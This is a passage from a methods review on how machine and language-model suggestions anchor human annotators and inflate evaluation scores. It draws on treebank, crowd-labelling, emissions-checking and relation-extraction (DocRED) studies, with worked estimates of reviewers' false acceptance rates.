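| Reviewer had approved a choice only RBG made | 73.8% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| Reviewer had approved a choice both parsers made | 51.9% | 58.5% | 51.6% |

The figures show how often judges preferred the human-based label, which they usually did. The preference was strongest where a reviewer had approved a label that only one parser proposed. Where both parsers had made the same choice, the judges were almost evenly split, except on heads. Most of the harm to label quality therefore came from parser-specific bias, while much of the shared bias came from cases where the parsers' choice was about as good as the human one.

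These verdicts also give a rough estimate of how much of the parsers' higher scores reflected real accuracy. Turbo gained 6.9 points when its own reviewed output became the reference. If the human label was right in about 60% of the cases behind that gain, some 4 points were errors that the reviewers had missed, and the rest were correct analyses missing from the human-based set. Turbo's true accuracy would then be about 85%, roughly halfway between its two scores, and the reviewers would have accepted a little over a quarter of its errors. The reviewers were trained students who had to mark every approval, so the estimate may not hold for crowd workers reviewing a language model's suggestions.

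The comparison was slightly uneven, however, because two people had worked on each sentence in the human-based set but only one on each sentence in the parser-based sets. In the human-based set, reviewers changed the head or relation of about 5% of the words that the first student had labelled. Some of the judges' preference may therefore come from this extra review rather than from the absence of a machine. A fairer test would add a second reviewer to the parser-based sets or compare them with the human labels before review.

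The result was closer in *THIVLVC* (Pommeret, Wagret and Deret, 2026), which used the language model Gemini 3 Flash to revise an ordinary parser's analysis of Latin sentences. Two annotators examined 300 places where the revised analysis differed from the reference, without knowing which version was which. They preferred the same version in 167 cases, choosing the system's in 89 and the reference in 78.

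Chance could easily produce that difference, and the annotators leaned in opposite directions overall, with a kappa of only 0.49. Some of the differences were about conventions, such as whether to mark an adverb as spatial. In others, the same construction had different reference labels in two sentences. Like several of the question-answering studies, this one reviewed only mismatches.

### Why agreement on the same output proves little

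Researchers often report agreement between annotators as evidence that the labels are good. Agreement is poor evidence when both annotators corrected the same model output, because an error that both overlook counts as agreement.

Suppose a parser gets 15 words in 100 wrong, and each of two reviewers fixes 9 of those errors. If both miss the same 6, perhaps because those are the hardest to notice, they agree on every word and are each 94% accurate. Two people who label the text from scratch might also make 6 mistakes each, but on different words. They would then agree on only 88% of the words, though they are just as accurate. Reviewers who overlook the parser's errors independently would still agree on about 93%.

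The lower disagreement among correctors in the Penn Treebank experiment could therefore come from better labels, from shared suggestions or from both. To measure agreement without shared suggestions, Berzak and colleagues had two students label each of 300 sentences from scratch, all taken from the Penn Treebank's usual test section. Two others then each reviewed one version, which removed some slips but kept the versions independent. Agreement on labelled attachments rose from 88.3% to 90.3% after the review.

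Agreement on tags after review was 95.65%, although taggers had scored above 97% on the same treebank for over a decade. Taggers could score higher without being better than people at grammar because they had learned from the treebank's own labels. They could therefore reproduce its conventions, including those introduced through the correction of an earlier tagger's output.

Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, found that a tagger's suggestions can affect agreement and accuracy differently. Two annotators tagged 50 Penn Treebank sentences by hand. They later corrected machine tags for the same sentences, half from a tagger with 96.4% accuracy and half from one with 81.6%.

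| Annotator and tagger | Accuracy from scratch | Accuracy when correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger annotator, good tagger | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Weaker annotator, good tagger | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Stronger annotator, poor tagger | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Weaker annotator, poor tagger | 94.6% | 95.2% |

With the good tagger, chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.947 to 0.983, but only the weaker annotator became more accurate. The stronger annotator made fewer random mistakes but more systematic ones, such as labelling past participles as adjectives, an error the tagger also tended to make. Following the machine can therefore help annotators who make more mistakes than it does, but lead better annotators to repeat some of its errors.

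These samples are small, and the stronger annotator's drop with the poor tagger amounts to about 12 words. Fort and Sagot thought the mistakes were so obvious that they must have come from lapses in concentration, and both annotators said they concentrated less when correcting. They had also seen the sentences before, which should have helped them. Still, correcting the good tagger's suggestions instead of tagging from scratch cut the time for ten sentences from 7.5 and 11.5 minutes to about 2.5 minutes for each annotator.

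### No measured loss in Czech

In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion about pre-annotation. They planned to add syntax labels to about two million words of Czech and wanted to know whether annotators could safely start from a parser's output.

Four annotators worked on eight passages of 1,250 words, taken from a Czech translation of *Wall Street Journal* articles. For each passage, two corrected the parser's output and the other two annotated from scratch, and the pairs swapped roles between passages. On some passages they also had automatic rule checks, an existing analysis of each sentence's meaning, or both.

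Without these aids, the finished labels had a labelled attachment score of 95.0% when annotators corrected the parser and 94.5% when they worked from scratch. With both aids, the scores were 96.6% and 96.8% respectively. Neither difference is large enough to show that one method was better. Without the aids, annotators agreed more on relations when they corrected the parser (a kappa of 0.99) than when they worked from scratch (0.96). The researchers suggest that the parser's output influenced the annotators' judgements but did not make the labels worse.

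They also report that working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long on average. This seems to be an average of each annotator's own ratio, since the total time was only about 1.4 times as long. The benefit varied greatly between annotators. One took 2.4 times as long from scratch, and another only 1.1 times. For a single pass over two million words, they estimate that the parser's suggestions and both aids together would save about 2,000 of 5,400 hours.

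Each score had a standard deviation of about half a point, so the experiment could have missed a true drop of around one point in the labelled attachment score.

### Why the English and Czech results differ

| | Berzak and colleagues | Mikulová and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | English learners' essays | Czech translations of news articles |
| Parser's labelled attachment score | About 82% | About 91% in an earlier test, lower in the experiment |
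| Annotators | Five trained students | Four annotators in pairs balanced by experience |
| People per sentence | Two for human-based labels, one for parser-based | One for each version |
| Guidelines | Universal Dependencies, version 1, with added rules for learners' errors | A long-established Czech scheme, slightly revised |
| Measure of quality | Blind ranking by another student | Match with labels settled after comparing four annotations |

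The parser's accuracy probably explains part of the conflict. A parser that scores 82% makes about twice as many errors as one that scores 91%, so more will remain after review if reviewers miss the same share. However, a more accurate parser's errors may be mainly subtle ones, which are harder to notice.

The extra human review may matter more. In both the Penn Treebank and the Czech experiments, one person worked on each version, and neither experiment found that correcting machine output reduced quality. Berzak and colleagues had a second person review the human-based labels and found those labels better. All three results would fit together if one person correcting a decent parser's output did about as well as one person labeling from scratch, and two people did better than either.

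Guidelines could also contribute. Learners' essays contain constructions that are hard to analyse even with special rules, and a suggestion has more influence where several answers seem reasonable. The Czech scheme follows traditional grammar and had been in use since the 1990s, so it probably left fewer choices open. The annotators' skill is a less likely explanation, because Berzak and colleagues' students had months of experience with learners' essays.

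The Czech study measured quality in a way that favours pre-annotation. Its designers made the final labels by comparing four annotations of each passage, two of which had started from the parser's output, and settling the disagreements. If both annotators who started from the parser's output kept an error, while the other two disagreed with it and with each other, the error had the most support. Any mistake that all four made went unnoticed. The designers had written the guidelines, which limits this problem, but their labels were not independent of the parser. In Berzak and colleagues' ranking, the judge at least had not worked on the sentence before and did not know the sources.

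### Equal accuracy can still mean a biased test

Even if the Czech labels lost no accuracy, they could still favour the parser that supplied the suggestions, because scores depend on which labels are wrong. Suppose two parsers are each 90% accurate and make unrelated mistakes, and a reference set is 95% accurate. If the set's errors are unrelated to those of either parser, both score about 85.5% (0.90 × 0.95). If the set's errors are all copied from parser A, then A scores 95%, because the 5% of labels that are wrong match its own mistakes and are counted as correct. Parser B still scores about 85.5%, so a reference set of the same accuracy now puts A nearly 10 points ahead of an equally accurate parser.

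Mikulová and colleagues measured the accuracy of the labels but did not separately report the parser's scores against the corrected and from-scratch versions. They released the individual annotations, so other researchers could make that comparison.

The completed treebank offers a weak hint of bias. *Prague Dependency Treebank* (Mikulová, Mírovský and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection with hand-annotated syntax for 3.4 million words and punctuation marks. A parser trained only on the collection's older newspaper section scores 92.6% on text from that section and 93.6% on the translated articles. In the earlier study, a similar parser scored slightly lower on the translated articles (90.9%) than on the newspapers (91.4%). This reversal could come from labels made by correcting the parser's output, but it could also come from revised guidelines or easier test sentences.

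### Reducing the machine's influence

Labels on which both parsers agreed did little harm, so Berzak and colleagues propose that people review only those and label the rest from scratch. This would keep much of the time saving, but they did not test it. The Penn Treebank project had done something similar, though its aim was to save annotators from undoing bad guesses. Its parser left a phrase unattached whenever it could not determine where the phrase belonged, so annotators had no firm suggestion to follow in many of the hardest cases.

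Another option is to give each annotator output from a different system. Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff (2025) did this in *Pre-annotation Matters* for an Alsatian dialect with no parser of its own, using tools for German and related dialects and the language model Mistral Large. Two annotators corrected different suggestions for each sentence, then discussed their differences and agreed on a final version.

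The annotators' individual corrections matched the suggestions more closely than the final version did, by about 3 to 5 points of labelled attachment, depending on the tool. Some labels that one annotator had accepted therefore changed after discussion with another who had started from a different analysis. If both had corrected the same output, they might have kept the same errors without discussing them. Ordinary mistakes and changing guidelines could also explain some of the changes, and the study had no comparison group that annotated from scratch.

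A project with only one annotator cannot use this protection. In *Correction as Annotation* (Pizzorno, 2026), a single expert corrected parses of medieval household inventories from Marseille over nine rounds, and a new parser was trained on all the corrections after each round. In 33 hours of annotation, the labelled attachment score rose from 48% to 92% on a fixed test of 200 sentences. Anchoring cannot plausibly explain a rise that large, but the test's syntax labels also came from correcting a parser's output, so the final score may be somewhat too high.

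Pizzorno also proposes measuring progress by the share of words that the annotator corrects, which requires no separate reference set. This share fell from 54% to between 14% and 18%. The drop is consistent with the large improvement on the test, but a lower correction rate alone could also mean that the annotator had begun to trust the parser more.

When the same phrase appeared in different rounds, the expert labelled its heads and relations identically 99.65% of the time. Pizzorno calls this consistency rather than agreement between annotators. By the later rounds, the suggestions came from parsers that had learned from the expert's earlier decisions, so a parser could suggest one of the expert's own mistakes and the expert could approve it again.

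## Theme labelling and data extraction: crowd workers reviewing AI suggestions

Treebank projects train their annotators for weeks or months, but many other datasets come from crowd workers who read some instructions and start labelling. These workers increasingly start from a language model's suggestions. Two experiments from 2025 tested how such suggestions affect their work, and both were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their hypotheses before collecting data. In one experiment, workers labelled the themes of conversations, where several answers can be reasonable. In the other, they checked figures from company reports, where an answer key exists.

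### Three ways of showing suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) used small-group conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Community workers had written a codebook of 20 defined themes, such as the influence of employers on health decisions or mistrust of the vaccine. Five crowd workers read each of 200 quotes and ticked every theme that applied. A theme entered the reference labels if at least three of the five chose it.

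A control group saw only the quotes. Three other groups also saw themes suggested by GPT-4: one as a plain list, one as a list described as coming from AI, and one as boxes already highlighted on the form. The researchers repeated the plain-list condition with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, and repeated the control and plain-list conditions on conversations from Boston. Altogether, 410 people produced more than 7,000 annotations.

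The researchers had expected suggestions to save time, but the assisted groups were slower. The control group averaged 54.3 seconds per quote, compared with 66.2 seconds with highlighted boxes, about 78 with either of GPT-4's lists and 91.1 with Llama's list. In the Boston data, the average rose from 72.2 to 84.4 seconds.

The comparison is uneven because the assisted groups also had to rate how helpful each set of suggestions was. Answering that question could explain the whole 12-second difference for highlighted boxes, though probably not all 37 seconds for Llama's list. Even so, the figures give no evidence of a large time saving. Annotators still had to read the quote, and those given a list of suggestions had to read that too.

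Suggestions may save more time when annotators have more to fill in. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) had two annotators judge whether each of 24 emotions and other qualities applied to short Polish texts. Labelling without the model's answers took about 50% longer than checking them, and agreement was only slightly lower. However, the checking trial covered only 40 texts.

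### How far the labels moved

The suggestions strongly influenced the labels. The table gives the average share of a model's suggested themes that annotators also chose. The unassisted column compares the control group's labels with GPT-4's suggestions, which that group never saw.

| Annotators who had to choose the theme | Unassisted | With GPT-4's suggestions | With Llama's suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
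| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81% to 87% | 65% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56% to 65% | 53% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28% to 38% | 30% |

All five annotators chose 8% of GPT-4's themes without help and 38% when the boxes were already highlighted.

Majority voting can magnify this influence in the reference labels. Suppose each of five annotators independently has a 45% chance of choosing a certain theme. A majority will then choose it 41% of the time. If seeing the theme suggested raises each person's chance by 25 points, to 70%, a majority will choose it 84% of the time, an increase of 43 points.

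The models also scored much higher against the new labels, although their outputs had not changed. GPT-4's average F1 over the 20 themes was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its plain list. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the labels came from people who had seen Llama's list.

The effect varied widely between themes. For health education by community organisations, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. For hopes about life after the pandemic, it stayed at 0.81.

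### One theme through the numbers

The theme "Basing decisions on data" applies when a speaker mentions considering data, research or evidence in deciding whether to get vaccinated. By majority vote, unassisted workers found it in 4 of the 200 quotes, while workers who saw GPT-4's list found it in 19. GPT-4's F1 for the theme was 0.36 against the unassisted labels and 0.81 against the assisted ones.

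These counts and scores are consistent only if GPT-4 suggested the theme for 18 quotes, including all 4 that the unassisted crowd had found. The assisted majority then accepted 15 of the 18 and added the theme to 4 other quotes. GPT-4's precision therefore rose from 22% (4/18) to 83% (15/18), while its recall fell from 100% to 79% (15/19). An appendix to the paper reports 12 suggestions, but with 19 labels from the assisted majority, the F1 could then be at most 0.77.

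The four additions could be ordinary variation between crowds, or annotators who had seen the theme suggested for some quotes may have begun to look for it in others.

The change would affect a study of vaccine decisions as well as the model's score. In the unassisted labels, data was the rarest of the three personal motivations, with 4 mentions, compared with 16 for getting back to normal and 21 for not wanting to catch the virus. In the assisted labels, data tied for second.

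### Whether the unassisted crowd is a fair yardstick

The unassisted annotators did not agree well with one another, so their labels should not be treated as the truth, and the rise in F1 may not be entirely inflation. In a preliminary test, 15 workers labelled 19 of the New York quotes, and Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was low to medium depending on the theme.

Some of this disagreement probably arose because annotators missed themes. An annotator with 20 definitions to consider can easily overlook a passing mention of a study, and a majority vote then removes any theme that only one or two people noticed, even if all five might have accepted it had someone pointed it out. Some of GPT-4's accepted suggestions could therefore be correct themes that most annotators missed.

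The codebook may also have caused confusion. The published version uses the same remark, about a church helping someone find childcare, to illustrate both the fear of catching the virus and the influence of civic organisations.

The two models agreed with each other (average F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with the unassisted crowd. They may have applied the definitions more consistently than people did, or they may have shared a misreading. Their scores against the assisted labels don't show which. Two systems that were each right about 80% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree about as often as these two did, but so might two systems whose suggestions people had copied.

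A useful test would be to score GPT-4 against the labels from people who saw Llama's suggestions, as Berzak and colleagues did with their two parsers. If GPT-4 still scored about 0.79, the suggestions had probably helped people notice themes they would otherwise have missed. A score near 0.62 would suggest that people had followed whichever model's suggestions they saw. Schroeder and colleagues don't report this comparison, but they released the annotations needed to make it.

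The community workers who wrote the codebook had themselves labelled quotes from the conversations. Their labels may be a better reference, but the paper does not compare either crowd's labels with them.

Without such a comparison, the experiment shows that suggestions changed the test in the models' favour, but it doesn't show how much of the 0.32 gain was undeserved. The annotators' impressions are little help, because those who saw suggestions generally felt more confident but did no better or worse on questions designed to check their understanding. The researchers had chosen those questions because nearly everyone agreed on the answers, so they could not show whether suggestions swayed people in doubtful cases.

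### Dependent verification in survey research

Survey researchers studied this problem long before language models existed. For instance, when people describe their jobs in their own words, one coder assigns each description to an occupational category and a second coder verifies the category. In dependent verification, the second coder sees the first code and looks for errors. In independent verification, the second coder codes the original answer without seeing the first code.

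In *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012) report that coders who saw the first code missed at least 50% of the errors. Their false acceptance rate *f* was therefore at least 0.50, about twice the rough estimate for the trained students who reviewed parser output.

*Confirmation Bias in Housing Unit Listing* found a similar weakness in housing lists. Before drawing a sample of homes, survey organisations send workers to list every home in an area. The study had workers list the same areas repeatedly. Those who updated an existing list added only 81% of the homes missing from it, and they also tended to leave in entries that did not belong.

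Independent verification finds more errors, but Lyberg and colleagues note that it costs more, is harder to organise and introduces its own errors. When two independent codes differ, someone still has to decide which is right.

### Checking emission figures from company reports

Eckman and Kreuter, two of the survey researchers, later helped apply these ideas to AI suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 crowd workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and participants had to decide whether it was correct. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 covers purchased electricity and Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions. Experts had already established the right answers.

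The suggestions did not really come from an AI system. The researchers wrote them, imitating errors that language models had made on the same kind of table. This let them control which suggestions were wrong while varying three features of the task:

| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| First three suggestions | All correct | All wrong |
| Rejecting a suggestion | No further work | Participant must enter the correct value |
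| Bonus | None | £0.75 for the most accurate 10% |

Each of the three features had two versions, and the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the eight combinations. Each feature tested an expectation from research on people's checking habits: people may avoid rejecting an answer if that creates work, their first impression of a system may affect how closely they check it later, and a bonus might make them more careful.

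Everyone then saw the same seven remaining suggestions, four wrong and three correct. The researchers measured performance only on these, using two error rates:

undercorrection = wrong suggestions accepted / all wrong suggestions

overcorrection = correct suggestions rejected / all correct suggestions

Undercorrection is the same as *f*, and overcorrection is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the true acceptance rate.

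Having to enter the correct value made participants reject fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct. The paper's abstract emphasises that they accepted more wrong suggestions, but the two effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy was 68% when participants had to supply a correction and 66% otherwise. A regression that also accounted for age, attitudes and other differences found no change in accuracy.

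Because four suggestions were wrong and three were correct, accuracy could stay level only if overcorrection fell by more percentage points than undercorrection rose. Participants who had to supply corrections therefore distinguished good suggestions from bad ones at least as well as the others. One possible reason is that someone who has to look for the right value may discover that the suggestion was correct. The extra undercorrection is still a loss for a team trying to find every error in a dataset, but it matters less for a team scoring a system, provided that the team measures *s* and *f* and corrects the score.

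The other two features had no clear effect. Participants were no more suspicious after three wrong suggestions than after three correct ones. The bonus did not improve accuracy either, perhaps because it was small and only one participant in ten could win it, or because the hard items required knowledge rather than effort.

The kind of error made far more difference than any of the three features:

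| Error in the suggestion | Participants who caught it | False acceptance rate (*f*) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistyped digits | 82% | 0.18 |
| Value from the wrong year or scope | About 77% | 0.23 |
| Value that broke one of the task's rules | 31% | 0.69 |

The rules, such as the requirement that a figure cover the whole company, appeared at the bottom of every screen, but most participants still accepted a value that broke one of them. A suggestion for a BlackBerry table was correct, but participants had to know two ways of calculating emissions from electricity to judge it, and only 21% did so correctly.

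These differences could distort a comparison between systems. Suppose two systems each extract the right figure 80% of the time, and checkers accept 90% of the right figures. If one system's errors are all mistyped digits, its verification rate is 75.6%. If the other's errors all break the rules, its rate is 85.8%. The two systems are equally accurate, but the second scores about 10 points higher because its errors are harder to find.

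Beck and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment had no group that worked without suggestions. The experiment therefore can't show how many of the missed errors came from anchoring. People extracting the figures themselves might have broken the same rules just as often.

### Experts and students with better preparation

Experts should be harder to mislead than crowd workers. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (Schulz, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) tested this on short German texts in which medical students and trainee teachers explained how they had reached a diagnosis. Experts marked the passages where a student proposed a hypothesis, gathered evidence, weighed it or drew a conclusion. Five experts worked on the medical texts and four on the teaching texts. In each field, two experts received no suggestions and the rest saw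 suggestions from a model with an F1 of about 0.6.

The experts accepted 56% of the suggestions in medicine and 54% in teaching, and many of the rejected suggestions were wrong only about where a passage began or ended. Experts who saw suggestions agreed with the model more than those who did not, by about 0.1 on a version of Krippendorff's alpha. Before the suggestions began, the two groups had agreed with the model almost equally.

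Schulz and colleagues call this bias negligible, because experts from different groups agreed with each other about as well as the two who worked without suggestions. That is reasonable if the aim is to produce usable labels. It is less reassuring for evaluating the model, since agreement rises from 0.42 to 0.52, a sizeable gain for a system whose output has not changed. The gain in the crowd experiment was larger, but the two studies used different measures and tasks.

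Agreement among the teaching experts who received suggestions was between 0.76 and 0.80, but it fell to 0.72 when each expert's suggestions later came from a model trained on that expert's own earlier labels. The researchers attribute the drop to the different models steering the experts toward different labels. The personal models were also generally less accurate, which may have contributed.

Experts who saw suggestions also sped up more. Compared with their earlier work, they became 35% faster in medicine and 20% faster in teaching, while experts without suggestions became 21% and 11% faster. However, each field had only two unassisted experts, so one person could change the result. In medicine, one of the two became 36% faster and the other 6% slower.

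In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) studied 21 social science students who were given written guidelines but no other training. The students decided whether a tweet supported, opposed or merely mentioned government measures against Covid-19, or was unrelated to them. One group of seven worked without suggestions. Another saw suggestions from a fixed model, and a third from a model that later learned from each student's own labels.

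| Group | Match with expert labels | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 71% | 0.48 |
| Fixed model | 91% | 0.78 |
| Model that learned from the student | 83% | 0.65 |

The control tweets hardly tested whether students could catch errors, so this is weaker evidence that suggestions help novices than it looks. The control tweets came from the 200 expert-labelled tweets that the researchers had used to develop the model. The suggestions on them were right 97% of the time for the second group and 94% for the third, compared with 68% on tweets held back from training. A student who accepted every suggestion would have scored higher than either group's average.

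The same caution applies to the kappa of 0.78. The four experts who wrote the guidelines had reached only 0.54 when they labelled tweets independently. The students are unlikely to have understood the task better than the experts did, so much of their agreement probably came from seeing the same suggestions.

There is better evidence that most students were paying attention. The second group accepted 72% to 73% of suggestions and the third 68% to 69%, with no upward trend as they gained experience. Beck, Lee and colleagues also describe many sensible corrections, such as marking a tweet about Naomi Campbell's protective suit as unrelated to government measures. They removed one student who had accepted nearly every suggestion and spent less than a second on each tweet.

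### Confident wording and missed errors

In the emissions task, every suggestion used the same neutral sentence. Language models often write longer answers, and their tone can affect how closely people check the facts. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by giving several models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. The models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowd workers, who were told to use Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each response contained a factual error. The researchers then checked a subset more carefully.

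| Style | Crowd found an error | Researchers found an error | Most the crowd could have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column divides the crowd's rate by the researchers' rate, assuming that every error the crowd reported was real. On that generous assumption, *f* was at least 0.43 for cautious responses and 0.91 for assertive ones. The crowd reported the fewest errors in the assertive responses, which had the most, and the most errors in the cautious ones, which had the fewest.

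These rates are imprecise because the researchers checked only about 300 responses across five styles, so each rate probably depends on 6 to 14 erroneous responses. The researchers also knew what they were testing and describe their own labels as not strictly unbiased. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims to check. Still, the crowd's success at finding errors differed so much between the assertive and cautious styles that sampling alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

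A developer could therefore raise a model's verification rate by making it sound more certain, without making it more accurate. Correcting the score with an *f* measured on an earlier, more cautious version would not remove the gain.

### Which design choices lower false acceptance

Making people more willing to reject suggestions lowers *f*, but it may also lower *s*. Because rejecting a suggestion takes more work than accepting it, Beck and colleagues recommend that one group judge the suggestions and another supply the corrections. Their results imply that this split would catch more errors but also reject more correct answers. It therefore suits an audit, where the second group can restore correct labels that the first rejected. The split might also have lowered the very high acceptance rates in the entity-linking experiment, where workers who changed a link had to search for a better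 page.

Choosing sceptical checkers involves a similar trade-off. About 1,200 participants in the emissions experiment had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with more negative views accepted fewer wrong suggestions but rejected more correct ones. They were also more accurate overall, although the task favoured them, since rejecting all seven suggestions would have scored 57% and accepting them all 43%. The researchers suggest that AI developers, who probably view AI more favourably than most people, may miss errors when they evaluate AI systems.

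People who spent longer on the task also accepted fewer wrong suggestions and rejected more correct ones. This was not a randomised comparison, so it does not show that giving hurried checkers more time would have the same effect.

Telling people that suggestions come from AI seems to do little to reduce the suggestions' influence. In the theme-labelling experiment, annotators who knew this rated the suggestions about as helpful as the others did, and the majority still chose more than 80% of them. Leaving the boxes blank may help a little, because unanimous acceptance was most common when the form came with boxes already highlighted. A more reliable safeguard is to have other people label a random sample without suggestions, then have an expert settle the differences without knowing which group produced which labels. This measures the influence of the suggestions and costs much less than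 labelling everything twice.

Simple attention checks don't show whether workers will catch errors. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a response written for a different prompt, and the workers gave it the lower rating more than 97% of the time, but the same pool of workers missed most factual errors. Planted errors are a better test, but only if spotting them is hard enough. In the emissions task, planting only mistyped digits would have given an estimate of 0.18 for *f*, but the rate for values that broke the rules was 0.69.

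## Relation extraction: what reviewers fail to add and what each method costs

Planted errors can show how often reviewers accept a wrong suggestion, but not how often they fail to add a correct label that nobody suggested. The best evidence on these omissions comes from relation extraction, because two research groups relabelled the same documents, one from scratch and one by reviewing suggestions.

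Relation extraction means finding the facts that a text states about the people, places and things it names. A system records each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Riddarhuset, country, Sweden). In document-level relation extraction, the evidence for a fact may be spread over several sentences. The Riddarhuset example comes from an article about a Swedish orchestra. The first sentence mentions Sweden's capital Stockholm, and the fourth mentions concerts at Riddarhuset in Stockholm, so a reader has to combine the two to learn that Riddarhuset is in Sweden.

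Labelling such a text from scratch is laborious because any entity could have any relation to any other. With *N* entities and *R* relation types, there are *N*(*N* − 1)*R* possible relations. DocRED, the usual test set for this task, has about 20 entities per document and 96 relation types, which gives 20 × 19 × 96 = 36,480 yes-or-no decisions for a text of about 200 words. Only a few dozen of the possible relations are correct.

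### How annotators built DocRED

Yao, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *DocRED*, judged that labelling the introductions of 5,053 Wikipedia articles from scratch was not feasible, so they gave annotators suggestions. On average, 19.9 suggestions per document came from Wikidata and another 7.8 came from relation-extraction models. A fact in Wikidata, such as one person in the article being married to another, can be true without being stated in the text.

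The annotators had to remove wrong suggestions and add missing relations, and more experienced annotators then reviewed the result. They kept 57.2% of the suggestions from Wikidata and 48.2% of those from the models. The finished dataset has about 12.5 relations per document.

Unlike the crowd workers in the entity-linking experiment, these annotators rejected nearly half of what they saw, and they had explicit instructions to fill gaps.

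### What two experts found without suggestions

Huang, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?*, tested how well DocRED's annotators had filled those gaps. Two experts independently relabelled 96 randomly chosen documents, checking every pair of entities without seeing any suggestions. Each document took about half an hour. The experts agreed with a kappa of 0.68 and settled their differences by discussion. The researchers then added any DocRED labels that the experts had not found, assuming these were correct.

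| Labels for the same 96 documents | Relations | Share with a popular relation type |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions that DocRED's annotators kept | 1,167 | 56.5% |
| Relations that DocRED's annotators added | 47 | 36.2% |
| Finished DocRED labels | 1,214 | 55.7% |
| From-scratch labels, including DocRED's | 3,308 | 48.8% |

The suggestions lacked 2,141 of the 3,308 relations. DocRED's annotators added only 47 of these, so 2,094 (97.8%) were still missing after review. The paper's text gives this share as 95.7%, which doesn't match its table, but by either figure the annotators added very few of the missing relations.

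This is far worse than in the housing study, where workers who updated an existing list added 81% of the missing homes. A worker walking down a street can see a house that isn't on the list. A missing relation is much harder to notice, because it could involve any pair of entities.

Huang and colleagues think the method discourages additions. An annotator only has to look for evidence about two entities to judge a suggestion, but has to examine every pair of entities to be sure nothing is missing, which is the work the suggestions were meant to save.

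The relations that annotators added were mostly easy to spot. About 45% linked entities in the same sentence, compared with about 20% of the relations that remained missing. The researchers suspect that annotators added a few obvious relations and moved on. With only 47 additions, the pattern could also come from annotators reading the text normally and noticing relations between things mentioned close together.

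The effort of searching can't explain every omission. Some relations imply a reverse relation. If Paris is the capital of France, for example, then France's capital is Paris. An annotator who has approved one of these can add the other without rereading the text. Yet 64% of such reverse relations were missing from DocRED's training documents, according to *Ontology-Driven Structural Regularization for Document-Level Relation Extraction* (Menotti, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026). Annotators may have thought them redundant or seen their job mainly as judging the list.

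To measure how often reviewers fail to add missing labels, a project can remove some well-established labels from the suggestions and count how many the reviewers restore.

### A tilt toward famous subjects

The missing relations were disproportionately of less common types. Of DocRED's 96 relation types, 25 are among the 100 most used in Wikidata. These 25 types made up 56.5% of the kept suggestions but only 48.8% of the from-scratch labels. The relations that annotators added themselves leaned toward less common types, but were too few to change the balance.

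Relations involving well-known entities were also more likely to be labeled. In the article on the actor Michael Imperioli, DocRED lists him as a cast member of *The Sopranos* and *Law & Order* but not of *Detroit 1-8-7* or *Mad Dogs*, although the text describes his part in all four series in similar terms. The two missing series are less popular and have fewer links in Wikidata, so the annotators received no suggestion for them.

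This makes the labels especially misleading for one of the main uses of relation extraction, finding facts that a database doesn't yet contain. A system that mostly finds well-documented facts will get a DocRED score that overstates how well it finds new ones.

### Higher precision and lower recall for the same output

Huang and colleagues scored five systems trained on DocRED against both sets of labels. ATLOP, one of the strongest at the time, had typical results.

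| ATLOP's score | DocRED labels | From-scratch labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 66.3% | 90.3% |
| Recall | 59.1% | 29.5% |
| F1 | 62.5% | 44.5% |

The percentages imply that ATLOP proposed about 1,082 relations. DocRED's labels included 717 of these and the from-scratch labels included 976. So 259 of ATLOP's 365 apparent errors, or 71%, were real relations missing from DocRED's labels. Recall fell because the number of relations to find had nearly tripled.

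Posthoc verification would have corrected only the precision. If checkers with the experts' standards had reviewed ATLOP's output, and the researchers had added the 259 newly accepted relations to DocRED's 1,214, ATLOP would have found 976 of 1,473 known relations, a recall of 66%. That is higher than its original score and more than twice the 29.5% it achieved against the from-scratch labels. Checking one system's output adds only relations that system has already found, so it inflates the system's recall.

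The fuller labels made little difference to the ranking. The top three systems changed order, but they were within about a point of each other on both sets. The two weaker systems stayed fourth and fifth.

### Suggesting more relations

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting DocRED*, agreed that DocRED was badly incomplete but kept the method of reviewing suggestions. They attributed the incompleteness to the many gaps in Wikidata and the weakness of the original model. To build their revised dataset, Re-DocRED, they used suggestions from three much stronger systems, including ATLOP. They divided 4,053 documents into four parts and trained each system on three parts to make suggestions for the fourth. They also lowered the systems' confidence thresholds to get more suggestions.

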